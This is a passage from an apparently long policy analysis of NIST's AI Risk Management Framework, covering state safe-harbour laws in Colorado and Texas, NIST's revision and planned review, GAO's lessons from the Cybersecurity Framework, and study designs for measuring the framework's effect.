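Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have rewarded companies for using the framework. *SB 189* (Rice, 2026), a comparison of the state's old and new laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that a company would have had a defence if it discovered and corrected a violation and also complied with NIST's framework or another recognised one. The company had to discover the violation through feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or internal review, according to the risk and insurance publisher IRMI. The incentive was fairly well designed, because documents alone would not have qualified a company for the defence.

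Nobody could see how well this worked because Colorado replaced the Act before it took effect. The Act had been delayed until June 2026, and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law will apply from January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

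The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no defence based on a risk framework. As Rice notes, it also drops the old duties to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, maintain a risk management policy and assess impacts every year. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in its commentary *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, considers the loss of the defences less significant than it appears. Companies do have less to defend themselves against now that the duty of care is gone.

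The legislature replaced these duties with rights for the people affected. Companies must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision, such as one about a loan or a job. If the outcome is adverse, they must explain the tool's role within 30 days. On request, they must also offer a way to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and must not simply default to the tool's output. Correction and review could help someone refused a loan more than the lender's risk policy would, but only after the refusal and only if the person asks.

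Texas has had a defence linked to NIST's work since January 2026, but two law firms describe it differently. DLA Piper (2025) describes a separate safe harbour for substantial compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to the framework, or with another recognised framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats such compliance as a condition attached to one way of discovering a violation.

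The wording of the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) supports the second reading. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback, by testing, by following state guidelines or through an internal review. Only the internal review requires substantial compliance with a framework. A company that finds the violation by testing can use the defence without using the NIST framework, so the Texas law gives companies less incentive to adopt it than Colorado's would have.

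The Texas prohibitions also depend mostly on intent. The discrimination rule covers systems developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse result for a protected group does not by itself prove that intent. A lender whose model accidentally disadvantages older applicants has probably not broken this rule and needs no defence against it, although accidental harm is much of what the framework is meant to prevent. Any company, with or without a framework, can avoid a lawsuit by correcting a violation and documenting the correction within 60 days of the attorney general's notice.

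## What has become of the planned review, and what could it test?

NIST expects to formally review the framework by 2028, which would be a natural time to collect the missing evidence. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have announced a date or method for the review. NIST is already rewriting the framework because the White House told it to, but nothing it has published about the rewrite suggests that it is trying to find out how well the framework has worked.

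### What NIST has asked the public

NIST published its first request for information about the framework in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, eighteen months before it released the framework. NIST (2021) said the answers would help it write a draft. It asked what organisations found hardest about managing AI risks, how they defined qualities such as fairness and transparency, whether they treated AI as part of their wider risk management, and how far they were already identifying and responding to AI risks. The replies are public, so they offer a rough picture of practice before the framework, although only from organisations that chose to respond.

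In January 2026 NIST asked for case studies on securing AI agents, systems that can plan and take actions with little human oversight. The request, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), resembles item 6 of the Roadmap but cited the framework only as background. NIST also asked how widely developers and users of agents had adopted the relevant cybersecurity frameworks and what obstacles they faced. It could put almost the same question to users of AI RMF 1.0.

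Its more recent consultations are about other things. More than 400 people attended a workshop in May 2026 on handling AI incidents, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). In November, NIST (2026) invited comments on a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment. ("SI" is there because President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents other than statutes, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so the framework may get a new name too.)

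There appears to have been no public request or workshop on users' experience with AI RMF 1.0. NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, listed none in June 2026. The closest was probably the 2023 workshop at Carnegie Mellon, but it was about potential uses, and the framework was only six months old. NIST may well have heard from users privately. But it can bring 400 people together to discuss incidents, so it could presumably do the same for the framework.

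### The revision ordered in 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In a note above the framework's *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST says the plan requires it to remove mentions of climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from AI RMF 1.0.

The administration put this instruction in a part of the plan about free speech and American values, where it argued that AI bought by the government should reflect the truth and not social engineering. In a later *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House listed the plan alongside an order from the same month "to prevent woke AI in the Federal government". On this view, official guidance that treats misinformation as a risk can encourage companies to suppress lawful opinions, and guidance that promotes diversity mixes a contested political programme with technical advice.

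Critics object that the deleted subjects include real harms, such as a chatbot giving voters the wrong polling date or a tool putting disabled applicants at the bottom of a queue. These do damage whatever one's politics, and organisations may stop looking for problems that are no longer in their guide. The process is also in question, because NIST developed AI RMF 1.0, which it calls a consensus resource, over 18 months with more than 240 contributing organisations, whereas the White House chose these deletions itself.

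How much the framework changes will depend on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, is an obvious candidate for removal. MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias, doesn't use those terms, so NIST could leave it alone. Losing MEASURE 2.11 would matter far more to the city buying a rent-support tool than losing GOVERN 3.

In August 2026, NIST still described the revised version as in progress. Some websites have announced a version 2.0, but NIST does not appear to have published one, so AI RMF 1.0 remains the current version.

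NIST could complete this revision by deleting passages without consulting users, whereas the formal review is supposed to include input from the AI community. The danger is that NIST will publish the revised text for comment and count the comments as the review, when most of them would probably be about wording. The revision also makes progress harder to track, because an organisation that graded itself against the old subcategories can't compare its average with one based on a different list. NIST could reduce this problem by publishing a table of which subcategories it kept, changed or removed.

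### What happened with the Cybersecurity Framework

NIST published a similar voluntary framework, the Cybersecurity Framework, in 2014, and Congress had its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), review the results in a series of reports. One of these, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), found that only two of the nine federal agencies responsible for sectors such as energy and banking had a way to determine how widely organisations used the framework.

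GAO also interviewed 12 users, of whom four reported great improvement, six some improvement and two little. "Great improvement" could mean extra funding, or a reduction in risk, that the organisation would not otherwise have had. GAO's example of "some improvement" was a benefit that the organisation could have achieved without the framework, and one organisation in that group said it would otherwise have used a different framework. So perhaps only a third of the users thought the framework itself had made a significant difference, though the definitions were loose and some of the six may have meant more than the example implied.

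GAO picked the 12 organisations at random from industry bodies' lists of users, and those lists were unlikely to include organisations that had tried the framework and given up. Two of the 12 called themselves partial users because they followed an international security standard with overlapping content. A survey about the AI framework would have the same problem with companies that follow ISO 42001. Even so, asking users what they would have achieved without the framework was a good idea, and NIST could do the same at very little cost.

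The agencies and organisations gave GAO five reasons why it was hard to identify improvements across a sector: a lack of precise measures, the framework's voluntary status, the difficulty of isolating its direct impact, a lack of use cases, and no central place to share information. Seven of the 12 users mentioned the difficulty of isolating its impact, more than mentioned any other reason.

The Department of Energy raised this point when GAO recommended that agencies collect and report improvements. Energy companies take part in many security initiatives at once, and the department thought it could be misleading to credit any one of them. It also thought that collecting the information would make the framework less voluntary. GAO rejected both objections, and was probably right about the second, since a company can answer a survey without having to adopt anything. But the department's concern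 about attribution was reasonable, and GAO's reply that organisations could draw on several existing initiatives to report improvements did not really address it.

The Treasury made the more practical complaint that it could hardly survey all 800,000 organisations in the financial sector. A random sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the share of adopters to within about three percentage points, provided that those sampled replied. Getting replies is the harder problem, because the Treasury has no power to require them. In a 2022 follow-up, GAO reported that agencies had measured adoption in three of 16 sectors and had taken no steps towards doing so in nine.

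### Why a rise in incidents can be good news

NIST could try to avoid users' opinions altogether by counting incidents. The trouble is that good governance can make the count go up.

Suppose a lender's AI wrongly refuses 100 applicants in a year. The lender detects 20% of these mistakes, so it records 20 incidents. It then adopts the framework, improves the model and sets up a proper complaints process. The following year the AI wrongly refuses 70 applicants, but the lender detects 60% of the mistakes and records 42. Wrongful refusals fell by 30%, while recorded incidents more than doubled. If a rival with the same starting figures closed its complaints desk and detected only 10% of its mistakes, its recorded incidents would fall from 20 to 10 even though it still wrongly refused 100 applicants.

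Someone therefore has to estimate the harm independently of the lender's incident log. Outside reviewers could take a random sample of refusals from each year, including those nobody complained about, and judge them all by the same rules. If the lender refuses 2,000 people a year, a sample of 200 from each year would contain about ten wrongful refusals from the first year and seven from the second, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. The reviewers would need to read about half the files from both years to be reasonably confident that harm had fallen.

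Few organisations have data of this quality. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report known as AI 800-4, collected the obstacles from 87 papers and three workshops in 2025. The participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report is a catalogue of problems and does not estimate how common each one is, but several of them would directly affect a review:

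- AI incident databases each use their own criteria, and there is no central body to report to.
- Participants thought that incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage.
- Developers often don't know how their customers use a model.
- Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.
- Different uses of AI need different measures, so there is often no common figure to compare.

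Because public databases depend on news coverage, a comparison that used them could make the framework look less effective than it is. Journalists write more about famous companies, many of which endorsed the framework at its launch. Adopters might therefore appear to cause more harm than little-known firms only because they receive more scrutiny.

Rao and colleagues focused mainly on generative AI, which can produce different outputs for the same input. A conventional risk-scoring model is easier to check, which fits the contrast between the two systems in the 2026 simulation. A review could produce results sooner by starting with systems that make many similar decisions, such as those for loans or benefits.

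### Three ways to compare

Even perfect figures on harm would not show whether the framework works, because careful organisations may be the first to adopt it. If careful lenders wrongly refused 3 in every 1,000 applicants, careless lenders wrongly refused 10, and only the careful ones used the framework, adopters' error rate would be less than a third of the others' even if the framework had no effect. San José, for example, was already reviewing its technology purchases before it consulted the framework's list of subcategories. The comparison can also understate the framework's benefit if organisations adopt it after a scandal and so start out worse than average.

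The cheapest way to improve on the present evidence would be to have outsiders grade the same organisations twice, a year or two apart, on the same scale. They would need to see each organisation's test results, error records and examples of systems it had paused or rejected, as well as its policies. Two assessors should grade some of the organisations separately, because a half-point rise means little if assessors routinely differ by a full point.

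This would be decent evidence that governance had changed, but it wouldn't show that the framework had caused the change, because a new state law or a new chief information officer might have done so. It also wouldn't show that risk had fallen unless the assessors also sampled the systems' decisions. Cybersecurity offers a partial precedent. According to GAO, the Environmental Protection Agency found a 32% increase in the use of recommended controls at 146 water utilities. That is a useful measure of practice, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the controls stopped.

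Researchers could pair each adopter of the framework with a non-adopter of similar size in the same sector, with similar uses of AI and similar practices at the start, and compare how much each changed. If wrongful refusals fell from 10 to 6 per 1,000 among adopters and from 10 to 8 among their matches, the framework's estimated effect would be the difference between the two declines, a reduction of 2 per 1,000. Something that affected both groups, such as better models, would presumably explain the rest of the adopters' decline.

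To compare adopters with similar non-adopters, researchers would need to know who had adopted the framework, when and how thoroughly. They would also need records from the non-adopters, who have little reason to share them. Matching can only account for recorded differences. A chief executive who worries about AI may both adopt the framework and insist on fixing the model, and a researcher who had matched the company on size and sector would credit the framework with the fix. If non-adopters pick up the framework's ideas second-hand, as Richmond may have done, the comparison will understate its effect.

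A better test would have a group of public agencies start using the framework at different times, in random order. If 24 agencies took part and eight started every six months, the first eight could be compared with the 16 still waiting during the first six months. Careful agencies would be no more likely than careless ones to start early, and a new law or a better AI model would affect agencies in both groups. This deals with the Department of Energy's objection, because agencies could run other initiatives at the same time without spoiling the comparison.

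Anyone can download the framework, so researchers can't really withhold it. They could instead give organisations help with using it at different times, such as training and a specialist to lead the first assessment. A good result would then be evidence for the framework plus that help, which is more support than most organisations get.

Every agency would have to collect the same data from before the first group started until after the last group did. The agencies still waiting would have to look for errors as hard as the others did, or the detection problem would return. With only 24 agencies, one disastrous system could distort the figures on harm. Agencies also use AI for very different purposes, so the most practical common measures might be of governance, such as the share of systems tested before launch or the share of known faults corrected within three months. Researchers could measure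 harm directly in agencies that make thousands of similar decisions. Companies might respond differently because they have competitors and shareholders.

The GovAI Coalition that San José founded would be a sensible place to find volunteers. Even if the groups started only six months apart, the agencies would have to begin collecting data in the first half of 2027 to have results by the end of 2028.
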